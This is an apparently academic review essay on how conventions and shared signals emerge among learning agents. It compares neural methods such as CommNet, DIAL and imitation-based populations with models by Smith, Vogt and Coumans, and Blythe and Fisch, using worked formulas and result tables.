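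A defender of CommNet can also argue that the agents get no training feedback once they are in use, so their signals are not redundant then. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that worse performance without a channel does not prove that agents communicate, because the channel's extra connections may have helped the network to learn. But this benefit to learning cannot explain the lever results, which are far above the 67 per cent that agents can average without any information about each other.

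These replies address the claim that the signals are useless, but they do less to answer the claim that CommNet cannot explain how communication begins. An outcome can sometimes identify the topic, as it does whenever there are only two possibilities. More importantly, reward is only part of CommNet's training. The agents also share all their weights, and gradients pass between them through the messages. Both features connect the agents before they have any convention.

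Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a continuous channel, which makes the agents one big network, effectively gives each of them access to the other's internal states. In one CommNet experiment, for example, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a network to answer questions about short stories. They made each sentence of a story a separate agent, and the network added up the agents' final states to produce a single answer. Communication reduced the average error from 15.2 to 7.1 per cent, but it makes little sense to ask how the sentences agreed on a convention, because they are parts of one program that learned to combine its inputs.

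Foerster and colleagues defend gradients between agents by comparing them with human conversation, in which listeners constantly use facial expressions and other cues to show how well they understand. This comparison doesn't answer Blythe and Fisch, who would say that these cues are already communication. A gradient also gives the speaker more information than these cues do. A frown shows that something was unclear, but not how each small change to what the speaker said would have changed the listener's understanding.

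*Learning Translations* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) describes the joint exploration problem as a chicken-and-egg problem, and says that centralised training can solve it by letting gradients pass through the channel. This works for an engineer, but a theory of the origins of communication has to explain how separate creatures could solve the problem without connecting their brains.

However, Blythe and Fisch's claim that feedback presupposes a convention is too strong here as well. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) points out that agents in this field start with random weights, and that the field's central assumption is that nobody gives them a language. A gradient can pass through a receiver whose interpretations are completely random, so CommNet doesn't require an earlier convention. It does require access to the receiver's workings, which is just as big an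 assumption for an account of origins.

It is less clear that CommNet was meant to be such an account. Sukhbaatar and colleagues give lift control and sensor networks as examples of settings where agents need to communicate, and do not claim to explain human language. Foerster and colleagues are more ambitious. They open with the debate about how language emerged, and suggest that their results with channel noise offer a perspective on why language is discrete. The objection is more relevant to their work than to the CommNet paper, which is the one Blythe and Fisch cite.

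### What different set-ups take for granted

The objection looks very different for different training methods:

| Set-up | Example | What it takes for granted | Does the objection affect engineering use? | Does it affect explanations of origins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, delayed reward | RIAL without shared weights | Both agents can tell how things turned out | No | Only if they would have to communicate to find out |
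| Reward plus disclosure of the topic | Toquebiau and colleagues | The receiver can find out the topic another way | No | Yes, for the first conventions |
| Shared parameters | RIAL with shared weights | All the agents will use the same code | No | Yes, for how separate agents come to agree |
| Gradients across agents | CommNet, DIAL | Training has access to the receiver's workings | Only if the gradients still pass between agents in use | Yes |

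Many systems combine several of these. CommNet belongs in both of the last two rows, as does DIAL in its more successful version.

The set-up with separate agents and delayed reward presupposes the least, since neither agent has access to the other's internal states. It still assumes that the reward reaches both agents. In a simulation, the program gives both the same number at the same moment, but in nature the reward often doesn't reach both. Suppose an animal calls to direct its companion to food, and the companion finds the food out of the caller's sight. The caller will never learn that its call worked unless the companion comes back with food or somehow reports its success. The redundancy objection therefore applies if the companion has to report, but not if the two animals eat together.

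Learning is hard when so little is assumed, as RIAL's failure with four prisoners showed. Eccles and colleagues got such agents started by adding extra terms that bias them towards communicating but give them no information about meanings. There may also be a limit to how many meanings agents can learn this way, as Blythe and Fisch argue on separate grounds.

Toquebiau and colleagues say that their agents share only the symbols and the feedback on success, but the receiver is also told the topic after a failure. When a scene has many objects, this is much more informative than the feedback. The receiver uses the topic to learn to interpret the symbol correctly and to produce the same symbol itself to convey that topic. In a failed round with more than two objects, it can't learn either unless something identifies the topic.

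The receiver could also learn the topic without a gesture, by watching the sender walk over and pick up the object it wanted. The model would then assume that agents can observe each other's behaviour and work out its purpose, which many animals can do to some extent. But this works only for topics that are present and that the sender can act on. The model is more plausible as an account of how a population whose members can already point, or watch each other closely, comes to share a set of words.

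The objection does not count against using this method in engineering. A programmer who trains agents in a simulator usually knows the right answers and may as well use them. The agents need the signals later, when they have to act without those answers.

Agents that share weights send signals in the same way and interpret them in the same way. In principle, this could produce a convention without feedback. Suppose a receiver with random weights takes signal a to mean topic 1 with probability 0.6, and signal b to mean topic 2 with probability 0.55. A sender with the same weights could look up these probabilities and send a for topic 1 and b for topic 2. It would succeed 57.5 per cent of the time in the first round. If the receiver always chose the more likely topic, the code would be perfect immediately.

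This is an extreme version of the "obverter" strategy in the last row of the comparison above. According to Spike and colleagues, Michael Oliphant and John Batali showed that if agents have perfect information about how a population uses signals and choose accordingly, communication improves with every generation. Real agents have to estimate this from experience, but agents with identical weights start with perfect information about each other.

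CommNet and RIAL don't exploit this directly. Their networks use different weights for producing messages and for reading them, so the agents still have to learn to make the two fit. Sharing weights ensures from the start that all agents produce messages in the same way and read them in the same way. Foerster and colleagues take the results with four prisoners as evidence of how difficult it is for agents to learn the same protocol independently. Shared weights remove that difficulty, but an explanation of how conventions arise has to account for how agents overcome it.

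When agents share weights, the closest natural parallel to their signals is probably an inherited signal. Training changes every agent at once, much as evolution shapes an alarm call across a whole species. Such a model might therefore be more useful for thinking about innate signals than learned ones.

The objection to explanations of origins is strongest when gradients pass between agents. Toquebiau and colleagues, who work in the field, similarly argue that sharing gradients or internal representations prevents a model from capturing cultural evolution, in which individuals can learn only from what they observe.

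This assumption is easy to miss when the finished agents exchange discrete symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni write that a discrete bottleneck is what makes a simulation genuinely "multi-agent", but they have in mind systems like RIAL that learn from reward. Agents trained with Gumbel-softmax can also exchange discrete symbols in use, even though gradients passed between them throughout training. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) separates these systems from ones whose channel is discrete during training as well, so that no gradient crosses it. For the redundancy problem, this distinction matters more than whether the finished agents exchange discrete symbols.

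Passing gradients between agents is also the only case where the objection could affect engineering. The gradient with respect to a message contains as many numbers as the message. If robots in the field had a connection good enough to keep sending each other gradients, they could usually exchange their observations directly over it, and a narrow code would be redundant. The method makes sense when the connection exists only during training, or is too slow or expensive to use all the time.

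Even then, a redundant message can be useful if it makes the task easier to learn. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested a fully connected network that had access to all the agents' views and could combine them without restriction, so in principle it didn't need messages. But in the traffic task with the plain module, it failed 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for CommNet, and in the combat task it won only 17.7 per cent of its games. CommNet's structure seems to have made learning easier, which is a good reason to use it whether or not its messages count as communication.

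## Can a convention form without feedback on success?

Two agents can learn to understand each other without finding out whether a signal worked, as long as the receiver has another clue to the topic. In larger groups, simulated agents have ended up with many private vocabularies instead of a single convention. A mathematical model from 2025 suggests when a group can avoid this. Neural agents have also recently developed a shared code for photographs without any reward.

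### Learning a signal from its contexts

Without feedback, a learner's usual clue to a signal's meaning is the situation in which it occurs. Suppose a learner hears "dax" three times, first with a cup, a ball and a shoe in view, then with a ball, a dog and a hat, and finally with a ball, a cup and a key. No single occasion is enough to identify the meaning, but only the ball was there every time. Researchers use the term cross-situational learning for inferring a signal's meaning from the contexts in which it recurs.

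The receivers in Smith's model have to learn this way because they never find out what the topic was. Each receiver keeps a count for every pair of signal and meaning. When it hears a signal, it adds one to the count of every meaning that would single out an object in the current context. Its confidence in a meaning is that meaning's share of all the counts for the signal. For "dax", the counts add up to nine: three for the ball, two for the cup and one for each of the other four objects, so the receiver's confidence is 0.33 in the ball and 0.22 in the cup. It always chooses the meaning with the highest confidence, so it interprets "dax" as the ball even though its confidence is only 0.33.

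The sender also has to choose a signal without knowing how the receiver will interpret it. Oliphant and Batali's obverter strategy would solve this problem, but it requires access to the other agents' minds. Smith replaced it with what he calls introspective obverter, in which the sender consults its own lexicon and picks the signal that it would itself be most likely to interpret correctly. Smith's *Establishing Communication Systems without Explicit Meaning Transmission* (2001) gives the example of a sender that wants to express a meaning labelled 2-0 and has two candidate signals:

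| Signal | Count for 2-0 | Confidence in 2-0 | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| oij | 6 of 15 | 0.40 | 1-0, with 9 of 15 |
| gttr | 4 of 12 | 0.33 | 2-0, with 4 of 12 |

The signal "oij" has the higher count and confidence, but an agent with this lexicon would take it to mean 1-0, so the sender uses "gttr". This rule prevents pooling, since the sender never uses one signal for two meanings at the same time, but it also leaves many meanings without a signal. The sender can express only two of the eight meanings in Smith's extract from the lexicon, so it has to invent new signals for the other six.

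In the 2001 simulations, two agents communicated about a world of 100 objects. Each context contained five objects, so a blind guess would have been right 20 per cent of the time. The agents' success rate rose to about 90 per cent, then levelled off. When Smith had them build their private meanings from 100 features instead of five, it levelled off much lower. In both cases, the success rate closely followed how similar the two agents' meanings were, counting only meanings for which they had signals.

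The agents also accumulated synonyms. In one run, after 1,000 rounds, one agent would have interpreted any of five signals as the same meaning, and its partner had six signals for it. Smith attributes this to drifting meanings. A sender may coin a signal for a narrow meaning that the receiver doesn't have, and the receiver will then attach it to something broader. If the sender has the broader meaning too, it gradually adopts the receiver's usage. It then has no signal for the narrow meaning and must coin another, which drifts in the same way.

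Drift doesn't prevent agents from understanding each other. In Smith's 2005 simulations, the receiver in one generation became the sender in the next, and a new receiver learned from it. Learners kept about 80 per cent of the sender's words if a generation lasted 20,000 rounds, and 60 to 70 per cent if it lasted 5,000. After a few generations very little of the original vocabulary was left, but success within each generation stayed high.

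### More than two agents

A pair can get by as long as each agent understands what the other says, even if they use different signals themselves. Vogt and Coumans (2003), in *Investigating social interaction strategies for bootstrapping lexicon development*, tested what happens in larger groups. They compared three games, all with 100 possible meanings:

- In the observational game, joint attention shows the receiver the topic before it hears the signal.
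- In the guessing game, the receiver chooses among five candidates and gets corrective feedback if it is wrong.
- In the selfish game, the receiver also has five candidates but never learns which was the topic, so it counts co-occurrences like Smith's receivers.

Every agent had the same list of meanings from the start, which made the task easier than Smith's. With ten agents, the observational and guessing games both reached 100 per cent success after about 10,000 rounds. The agents also converged on the same words. Coherence, Vogt and Coumans's measure of how often, on average, agents would choose the same word for a meaning, rose to 1.00 in both games.

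The selfish game went differently. These were the results after 50,000 rounds:

| Agents | Success | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.5% | 0.83 |
| 10 | at least 93.4% | about 0.05 |
| 20 | 62.7% | 0.02 |

Ten agents understood each other more than 90% of the time but hardly ever chose the same word for the same meaning. The group used about 350 words for 100 meanings. Each agent kept its own vocabulary and learned to interpret the others', so the group communicated without a convention. This becomes less practical as a group grows, because each new member adds another vocabulary to learn.

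Lack of practice may partly explain the low success rate with 20 agents. Each took part in about 5,000 rounds, whereas both agents in a population of two took part in all 50,000. But lack of practice doesn't explain the low coherence, which levelled off early in the runs.

Vogt and Coumans suggest that the selfish game lacks competition between words. To create competition, an agent can weaken the associations between the word used and other meanings, and between the topic and other words, but it can't tell which associations to weaken unless it knows the topic.

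Replacing the agents over time helped a convention form. In another set of simulations, the adults left every 10,000 rounds, the learners took their place, and new learners joined. With ten agents, coherence reached about 0.85 after ten generations. Learners heard some words slightly more often than others, came to prefer them, and used them consistently as adults. A group of 20 reached only 84.3 per cent success, though its coherence was still rising at the end. These results depend on adults only speaking and learners only listening, which Vogt and Coumans acknowledge is unrealistic. In Smith's simulations, with one adult and one child at a time, success did not improve from one generation to the next.

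Cross-situational learning also fails if the contexts don't vary enough. In earlier experiments, Vogt had robots play the selfish game in a space with only three or four objects, and they did no better than chance.

Vogt and Coumans concluded that agents probably need joint attention or corrective feedback to get symbolic communication started. Blythe and Fisch argue that a much weaker form of shared attention is enough.

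### The Blythe-Fisch model

Each agent in Blythe and Fisch's model has a separate store of memories for every meaning. A memory records that the agent once interpreted a certain signal as that meaning. An interaction goes like this:

1. The sender and receiver each start with expectations about the topic, in the form of a probability for every meaning.
2. The sender draws a topic from its own expectations. It then draws a memory from that topic's store, with stronger memories more likely to come up, and sends the signal recorded there.
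3. The receiver multiplies its own expectation for each meaning by how often it would itself use the signal for that meaning. It draws its interpretation in proportion to these products, as Bayes' rule requires.
4. Without feedback, the receiver assumes that it understood correctly and stores the signal under its interpretation. With feedback, it does this only if it was right. If it was wrong, the older memories in that store fade and nothing replaces them.

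A new memory has a strength of 1. Whenever the agent adds another memory for the same meaning, the older ones lose a fraction λ of their strength. If λ = 0.01, a memory falls to half strength after about 69 newer ones, and the total strength in a store levels off at 1/λ = 100. The agent also has some permanent memories, which keep every signal possible, and α sets their strength. If α = 0.05, the ratio of permanent to learned memory is λα = 0.0005. This ratio determines how strongly forgetting pulls an agent back towards using all signals equally.

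Three other quantities describe the group:

| Quantity | What it measures | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty, C | How much expectations about the topic vary between interactions | The same expectations every time | Only one possible topic each time |
| Alignment, A | How well the sender's and receiver's expectations match | Unrelated | Identical |
| Variation, V | How much agents differ in the signals they use for a meaning | All agents the same | Each agent sticks to one signal |

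When C is small but not zero, the situation makes some topics slightly more likely than others without identifying any of them. Suppose there are 36 equally common meanings, C is 0.05 and A is 1. Before the agents have any code, the receiver guesses the topic correctly with probability AC + (1 − AC)/M, where M is the number of meanings. This is 7.6 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent without any hint. In Blythe and Fisch's simulation of this case, five agents with 12 signals developed a working code. Each signal had to cover several meanings, and the context helped the receiver choose between them.

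### How differences between agents help

It is not obvious why the agents should agree on anything. Each receiver learns from the others, so agents that use a signal more or less than average tend to move toward the average. One would expect these changes to cancel out and leave the average unchanged.

They don't quite cancel. In the simplest case, A is 1, two signals compete for one meaning, and the two agents use the first signal at rates φ + ε and φ − ε. If we leave out a factor that affects only the speed, the rates change by

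−ε(φ + ε)(1 − φ − ε) and +ε(φ − ε)(1 − φ + ε)

Suppose one agent uses the signal at a rate of 0.7 and the other at 0.5, so φ is 0.6 and ε is 0.1. The first agent's rate falls by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.021, and the second agent's rate rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The average rate for this signal, which was already the more popular one, therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.602.

The group tends to move towards the majority signal because an agent that uses two signals equally often changes its usage more readily than one with a clear preference. The product of the two signals' rates is 0.25 at an even split, 0.21 when one signal is used 70% of the time, and 0.09 when it is used 90% of the time. When most of the group favours a signal, the agents that use it less are usually closer to an even split, so they move further towards the majority than the others move away from it.

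In general, the average changes by ε²(2φ − 1). If the agents are identical, ε is zero and the average stays the same. If they used the signal at rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the average would fall by 0.002 and the other signal would gain. A majority that arises by chance can therefore grow into a convention, although no agent is trying to follow the majority. The differences between agents arise on their own because each agent hears a different random series of signals.

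### Two thresholds

Blythe and Fisch calculated when a group that uses every signal equally for every meaning will start to develop a code. They assumed a large, well-connected group and equally common meanings. With feedback on success, the condition is

M < 1/(λα)

With λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the limit is 1/0.0005 = 2,000 meanings. With more meanings than that, the receiver guesses correctly so rarely that any chance link between a signal and a meaning fades before success can strengthen it. This limit applies to forming a code. By another of their formulas, a group that already had a suitable code with 12 signals could keep it with up to about 6,500 meanings.

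Without feedback, the condition is

λα < C(1 − V)(A − (1 − V)/(1 + V))

The condition doesn't depend on the number of meanings. If C = 0.05 and V = 0.5, then (1 − V)/(1 + V) is 0.5/1.5 = 0.333, and C(1 − V) is 0.025. The condition becomes 0.0005 < 0.025 × (A − 0.333), so A must be greater than about 0.35. If V is 0, the last bracket becomes A − 1, which can't be positive, so identical agents never start to form a convention, however well aligned they are. Agents also fail to form one if V is 1, because the factor 1 − V is zero.

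The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because V depends on the other quantities. Blythe and Fisch estimate it as λ/(λ + 2p(1 + λα)), where p is the receiver's chance of guessing the topic before any code exists. Putting this estimate into the condition gives the following thresholds for a very large number of meanings, with the same λ and α:

| Certainty, C | Variation, V, at the threshold | Alignment, A, must exceed |
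|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

With C = 0.05, the agents need to be far better aligned than the illustration suggested. Stronger hints about the topic make receivers right more often, which keeps the agents' usage more similar and leaves smaller differences to amplify. Blythe and Fisch found the estimate most reliable when C is about as large as λ, as in the second row. Their simulations agreed well with the predicted thresholds, though small groups sometimes developed a code by chance when the theory predicted they would not.

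They attribute earlier failures in larger groups, including those in the selfish game, to this sort of luck averaging out. That may be only part of the explanation. In their terms, Vogt and Coumans's agents had perfect alignment and a certainty of about 0.19, so they had plenty of information about the topic. But the agents never forgot anything and could invent unlimited words. Letting them invent fewer words improved their vocabularies but left coherence low. Vogt and Coumans suggested forgetting as a remedy but didn't test it, and forgetting is one of the main differences between the two models.

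The comparison between the two thresholds is also less fair than it looks. If C stays at 0.05 and A is 1, the receiver's chance of guessing the topic never falls below one in twenty, even with a million meanings, so the context must rule out nearly all of them. The threshold for feedback leaves out such hints, so with a million meanings the receiver has only a one-in-a-million chance. Agents with both feedback and hints may well not face a limit of 2,000.

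### Does alignment bring the meaning in by another route?

If the alignment A is zero, the receiver's expectations are unrelated to the sender's topic, and no code can emerge without feedback. Information about the topic therefore has to come from the alignment when there is no feedback. A critic could say that Blythe and Fisch have simply replaced one unexplained channel with another.

Blythe and Fisch answer that alignment comes from shared intentionality, the capacity to attend to things and pursue goals together, which can exist without communication. Two people building a shelter can both expect the next remark to be about branches without having told each other so. The agents also have to learn to behave as others do in a given situation, which doesn't require communication either.

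This is a reasonable answer, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that a predator's attack communicates failure. Their example of perfect alignment is an unexpected dramatic event that draws both agents' attention. If an eagle's attack can communicate that a call failed, then the sight of an eagle can communicate what the next call will be about. If neither counts as communication, the redundancy objection doesn't apply to models in which the environment provides the reward either.

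Agents without feedback also do not necessarily get less information. The table compares the information a receiver gets from context with the information it would get from a reward if it had no context and guessed blindly. The figure for Blythe and Fisch averages over the expectations that their simulations generate.

| Model | Topics | Bits needed | Bits from context | Bits from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
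| Smith (2001), and the selfish game | 100 | 6.64 | 4.32 | 0.08 |
| Blythe and Fisch, with C = 0.05 and A = 1 | 36 | 5.17 | 0.97 | 0.18 |

In both cases the context supplies several times more information about the topic than a reward would. The signal is still needed, especially in Blythe and Fisch's model, where about four-fifths of the information is missing when the sender speaks. That is enough to avoid Smith's original paradox. But these models have an advantage over reward because of where their information comes from, not because they need less of it.

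Some evidence suggests that alignment matters when people create a code. In *Shared intentionality modulates interpersonal neural synchronization at the establishment of communication system*, 30 pairs had to develop a new way of communicating while a barrier kept them from seeing each other. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the partners' shared intentionality (r = 0.67) than with their cooperation (r = 0.41). These correlations don't establish causation, and the participants already knew a language.

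The model only simulates very simple agents, which all share a list of meanings from the outset. The program also creates the alignment directly, by giving the receiver a copy of the sender's expectations with probability A and unrelated expectations otherwise. The model therefore shows what follows if agents are aligned, but not how they could become aligned. Its agents are also assigned the roles of sender and receiver, and they treat every signal as something to interpret. By the standard that Blythe and Scott-Phillips applied to earlier models, this assumes part of what an account of origins has to explain.

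None of the agents is a neural network. Blythe and Fisch suggest, without having tested it, that a group of Transformers could develop a shared way of classifying things without reward if they had related views of the world and learned to predict each other's output.

### Neural agents without reward

Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues had already taken another approach in 2023 with the Metropolis-Hastings naming game. Two agents observe the same object, and each has a current name for it. The speaker proposes a name based on what it sees, and the listener either accepts it or keeps its own. They then swap roles. Neither agent receives a reward or any information about the other's internal workings.

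The listener judges a proposal by how well it fits its own observations. If c is its current name and c* is the proposed one, it accepts with probability

min(1, P(what the listener sees | c*) / P(what the listener sees | c))

It therefore always accepts a name that fits better than its own and sometimes accepts one that fits worse. The rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method for sampling from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly.

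Suppose there are two names, a and b. Given what the speaker sees, it proposes a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. The listener's observations are four times as likely under b as under a. If the listener's current name is a, it always accepts a proposal of b, so it changes with probability 0.2. If its current name is b, it accepts a proposal of a one time in four, so it changes with probability 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2. Over many rounds with these beliefs held fixed, it will use each name half the time. Someone who could see both agents' evidence would also consider the names equally likely, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. The two agents have in effect combined their evidence by exchanging names. In the full game their beliefs also change, because the listener learns from the names it accepts and becomes more likely to use them itself.

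*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026) applied a version of this method to about 118,000 everyday photographs. The agents exchanged captions of five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Each agent processed images with a pretrained network that stayed fixed during the experiment, but the parts that produced and interpreted captions started with random weights. For every photograph, the listener compared the speaker's caption with one of its own and trained on whichever it chose. No reward, shared loss or gradient passed between the agents.

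Ochiai and colleagues tested whether the acceptance rule mattered by trying several alternatives with two image networks of different sizes from the same family. Agreement in the table is a correlation, which is high if pictures that get similar captions from one agent also get similar captions from the other. The last column shows how often a caption from one agent picked out the right image from ten in the other agent's representation, where chance is 10 per cent.

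| How the listener decides | Agreement | Right image |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing how well the two captions fit what it sees | 0.87 | 62.0% |
| By a separate score for matching images and text | 0.72 | 38.3% |
| Accepts every caption | 0.77 | 15.8% |
| Accepts at random, at about the same rate as in the first row | 0.01 | 10.0% |
| Never accepts | 0.04 | 9.8% |

Agents that accepted every caption agreed strongly but communicated very little, because they used the same caption for many different images (pooling). They ended up with an average of 3.5 different captions for all the test images, while agents that used the Metropolis-Hastings rule had about 91. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence of a useful code. The listener's judgement of how well a caption fits an image seems to supply the pressure against ambiguity that Spike and colleagues identified as a requirement.

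This method assumes complete joint attention instead of using reward. The program shows both agents the same photograph, slightly cropped or flipped, and both treat it as the topic. This resembles the observational game more than the selfish game or the Blythe-Fisch model, in which the receiver has to work out the topic. During training, the captions are redundant in Smith's sense because the listener can already see what they are about. They become useful only when one agent has to identify an image from the other's caption, as in the retrieval test.

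The method also depends on the agents' networks representing images in similar ways. The right-image score was 75.5 per cent when both agents had the same image network, but 35.5 per cent when their networks represented images very differently. Each figure averages only three runs, and the researchers used a simplified form of the Metropolis-Hastings rule that is least accurate at the start of training, when the agents have no code.

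## Do trained agents end up sharing one convention?

Neural agents can understand each other almost perfectly without sharing a convention. They are much more likely to share one if every agent both sends and receives, and if receivers learn to copy the signals they hear. Even then, the convention usually works only within the population that formed it, because agents trained in other populations will have settled on different ones.

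### How a receiver can learn several codes

Like the agents in Vogt and Coumans's selfish game, a neural receiver can learn a separate code for each sender. If one sender uses signals a and b for cats and dogs, and another uses c and d, the receiver can understand both by learning all four signals.

Michel, Rita and colleagues explained in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (2023) why the usual way of training neural populations allows senders to keep different conventions. Half the networks only send and the other half only receive, and the program repeatedly pairs senders with receivers. The best possible receiver treats all the senders as a single source and uses Bayes' rule to work out which object each message probably describes. The senders therefore only need to avoid using the same message for different objects. If one sender used a for cats and b for dogs, and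 another did the reverse, a receiver that couldn't tell them apart would be right only half the time. Training discourages such clashes but doesn't reward agreement. In these experiments, clashes were easy to avoid because the agents had about ten trillion possible messages for 1.4 million photographs.

Measuring agreement therefore requires something other than the success rate. Toquebiau and colleagues give every agent the same scene and topic and record which symbol it uses. If u_w of the N agents use symbol w, the conventionality for that scene is

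Σ_w u_w(u_w − 1) / (N(N − 1))

This is the probability that two randomly chosen agents use the same symbol. If nine of ten agents use one symbol and the tenth uses another, it is (9 × 8 + 1 × 0)/90 = 0.8. If the ten split evenly between two symbols, it is (5 × 4 + 5 × 4)/90 = 0.44.

Agents can agree closely and still communicate poorly, as Ochiai and colleagues' agents did when they accepted every caption. When Toquebiau and colleagues allowed only two symbols for scenes of ten faces, conventionality was above 90 per cent, but the agents succeeded only 20 per cent of the time.

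### Learning to speak by listening

In Toquebiau and colleagues' model, each agent uses the same two small networks to send and receive. One turns an object into a list of 64 numbers, and the other does the same for a symbol. The similarity s(e, w) between object e and symbol w is the dot product of their lists, divided by 8 (the square root of 64).

A receiver picks the object most similar to the symbol it got. A sender gives each symbol a score:

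δ(w) = s(topic, w) − log Σ exp(s(other, w))

The sum runs over the other objects in the scene. A softmax turns these scores into the probability π(w) of choosing each symbol. After every round, each agent updates only its own weights, using these losses:

- **Sender:** −R log π(w), where R is the reward of 1 or 0.
- **Receiver, interpretation:** −log p(topic | w), the usual loss for a receiver.
- **Receiver, imitation:** −log π′(w), where π′(w) is the probability that the receiver would itself have used this symbol for this topic.

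The receiver's total loss is the interpretation loss plus 0.2 times the imitation loss. Suppose the receiver gave the true topic a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 0.69 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 1.15 if it would have used the same symbol with probability 0.1, and 0.71 if it would have used that symbol with probability 0.9.

The interpretation loss compares objects for a given symbol, so a receiver can score perfectly while accepting five different symbols for the same object. The imitation loss compares symbols for a given object, so making one symbol more likely makes the others less likely. This creates the competition between words that Vogt and Coumans thought the selfish game lacked. Both losses require the receiver to know the topic, which the program reveals after a failure.

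### Fixed and alternating roles

The main experiments used populations of ten agents and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. These are averages over ten runs on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, after 2 million interactions with ten faces per scene. The last column gives the number of symbols that made up 95 per cent of the agents' messages.

| Version | Success | Conventionality | Symbols in use |
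|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 97.4% | 82.7% | 36 |
| Without imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% | 77 |
| Fixed roles, without imitation | 88.5% | 13.8% | 62 |

Imitation made the agents agree more but succeed slightly less often. Alternating roles increased agreement much more, as the last two rows show. Adding imitation to the population with fixed roles raised its conventionality to only 18.9 per cent.

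Longer training didn't make agents with fixed roles as conventional as the full model. They needed about 20 million interactions to reach 95 per cent success, compared with 500,000 for the full model. At that point their conventionality was 16 per cent, against 74 per cent for the full model.

The results were even more extreme on ManyNames, a set of everyday photographs with two objects per scene. The population with fixed roles succeeded 97.9 per cent of the time with a conventionality of 1.6 per cent. Its five senders used about 20 symbols in total, while all ten agents in the full model used about four. Five private codes of four symbols each would explain the total of 20. If the senders had chosen from the same 20 symbols at random, they would have matched about 5 per cent of the time, so they seem to have been avoiding each other's symbols.

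Alternating roles helps because an agent uses the same similarity scores to send and to receive. When it learns to interpret a symbol as a certain kind of face, it also becomes more likely to send that symbol for that kind of face, so a usage can spread from agent to agent. A fixed receiver never sends anything, so what it learns cannot spread this way. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of alternating roles from the effect of using the same weights for both. An experiment in which agents alternated but had a separate network for each role would help distinguish these effects.

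When roles are fixed, conventionality also depends on the number of available symbols. It fell from 80.5 per cent with 10 symbols to 6.1 per cent with 500, which is expected if spare symbols let senders avoid clashes without agreeing on a convention. The full model used 31 to 35 symbols whether it had 35 or 500 available.

### Larger populations and newcomers

Toquebiau and colleagues then trained populations of different sizes on ManyNames, with an average of 100,000 interactions per agent:

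| Agents | Total interactions | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 5 million | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 95.9% | 92.0% |

In the largest population, any two agents met about 100 times on average, compared with about 11,000 in the smallest. This is good evidence that the agents weren't using a separate code for each partner. But ManyNames is an easy test because it requires only a handful of symbols, and it is less clear that a thousand agents would agree so well on a larger vocabulary.

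Frequent changes of partner also seem to help. Neural agents usually play a batch of 32 to 1,024 rounds with the same partner before updating their weights. In populations of 100 agents playing with celebrity faces, larger batches reduced both success and conventionality. Success also fell when agents updated after every round but kept the same partner for longer.

A shared code is easier for newcomers to learn. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents to describe colours, varying the weight on imitation, and stopped training each one when it reached 95 per cent success. They then added a new agent that only received messages. It needed about 10,000 interactions to reach the same success rate in populations without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 in those with the most weight on imitation. Imitation also reduces the number of symbols a newcomer has to learn, which probably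 explains part of the advantage.

*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) also found that three agents used signals in the same way about 98 per cent of the time after 10,000 episodes, and that they recovered near-optimal communication after a fourth agent joined.

### Symbols for bundles of features

To find out what the symbols meant, Toquebiau and colleagues recorded 100,000 interactions about faces that the agents had not seen in training. People had labelled every CelebA photograph for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, but the agents never saw these labels. For each symbol, the researchers calculated how much more often the topic had a given attribute than the other faces in the scene did.

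Most symbols were associated with a combination of attributes. The agents tended to use symbol 71 for smiling, young, blond faces, symbol 93 for older men with grey hair, and symbol 57 for younger men with light facial hair. These associations were also more consistent between agents than they were in the population with fixed roles.

The associations don't show which feature of a face prompted a symbol. Attributes often occur together in the photographs, and the agents may have responded to something nobody labelled, such as the lighting or the angle of the head.

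### Earlier population studies

Earlier neural studies of agent populations had mixed results. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) tested whether agents could understand their own messages. When two agents trained together, each developed its own way of speaking and the other adapted to it. Agents developed a common language only when more than two trained together.

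Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained up to 50 senders with 50 receivers, all in fixed roles. The receiver had to find the topic among 1,024 photographs. These are the success rates on new photographs:

| Population | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
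| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Adding agents made little difference. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) likewise found that simply enlarging a community did not consistently improve its language. Imitation did help in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, where the program periodically picked the most successful of several senders and trained the others to reproduce its messages. This requires something outside the agents to compare the senders' success, whereas Toquebiau and colleagues' receivers copy whoever they are playing with.

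Michel and colleagues attributed the missing size effect to every receiver adapting to every sender, which makes the whole population optimise the same thing as a single pair, however many agents it has. They therefore paired each sender with a receiver as the two halves of one agent, and trained the receiver only on messages from its own sender. The sender still earned rewards from other agents' receivers. Since those receivers no longer adapted to it, it had to send messages they could already understand.

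They tested this on 20 agents arranged in a ring, each of which trained only with its two neighbours and itself:

| | Usual training | Separated receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, training partners | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Photographs, new partners | 5.4% | 96.2% |
| Attribute lists, training partners | 99.9% | 99.8% |
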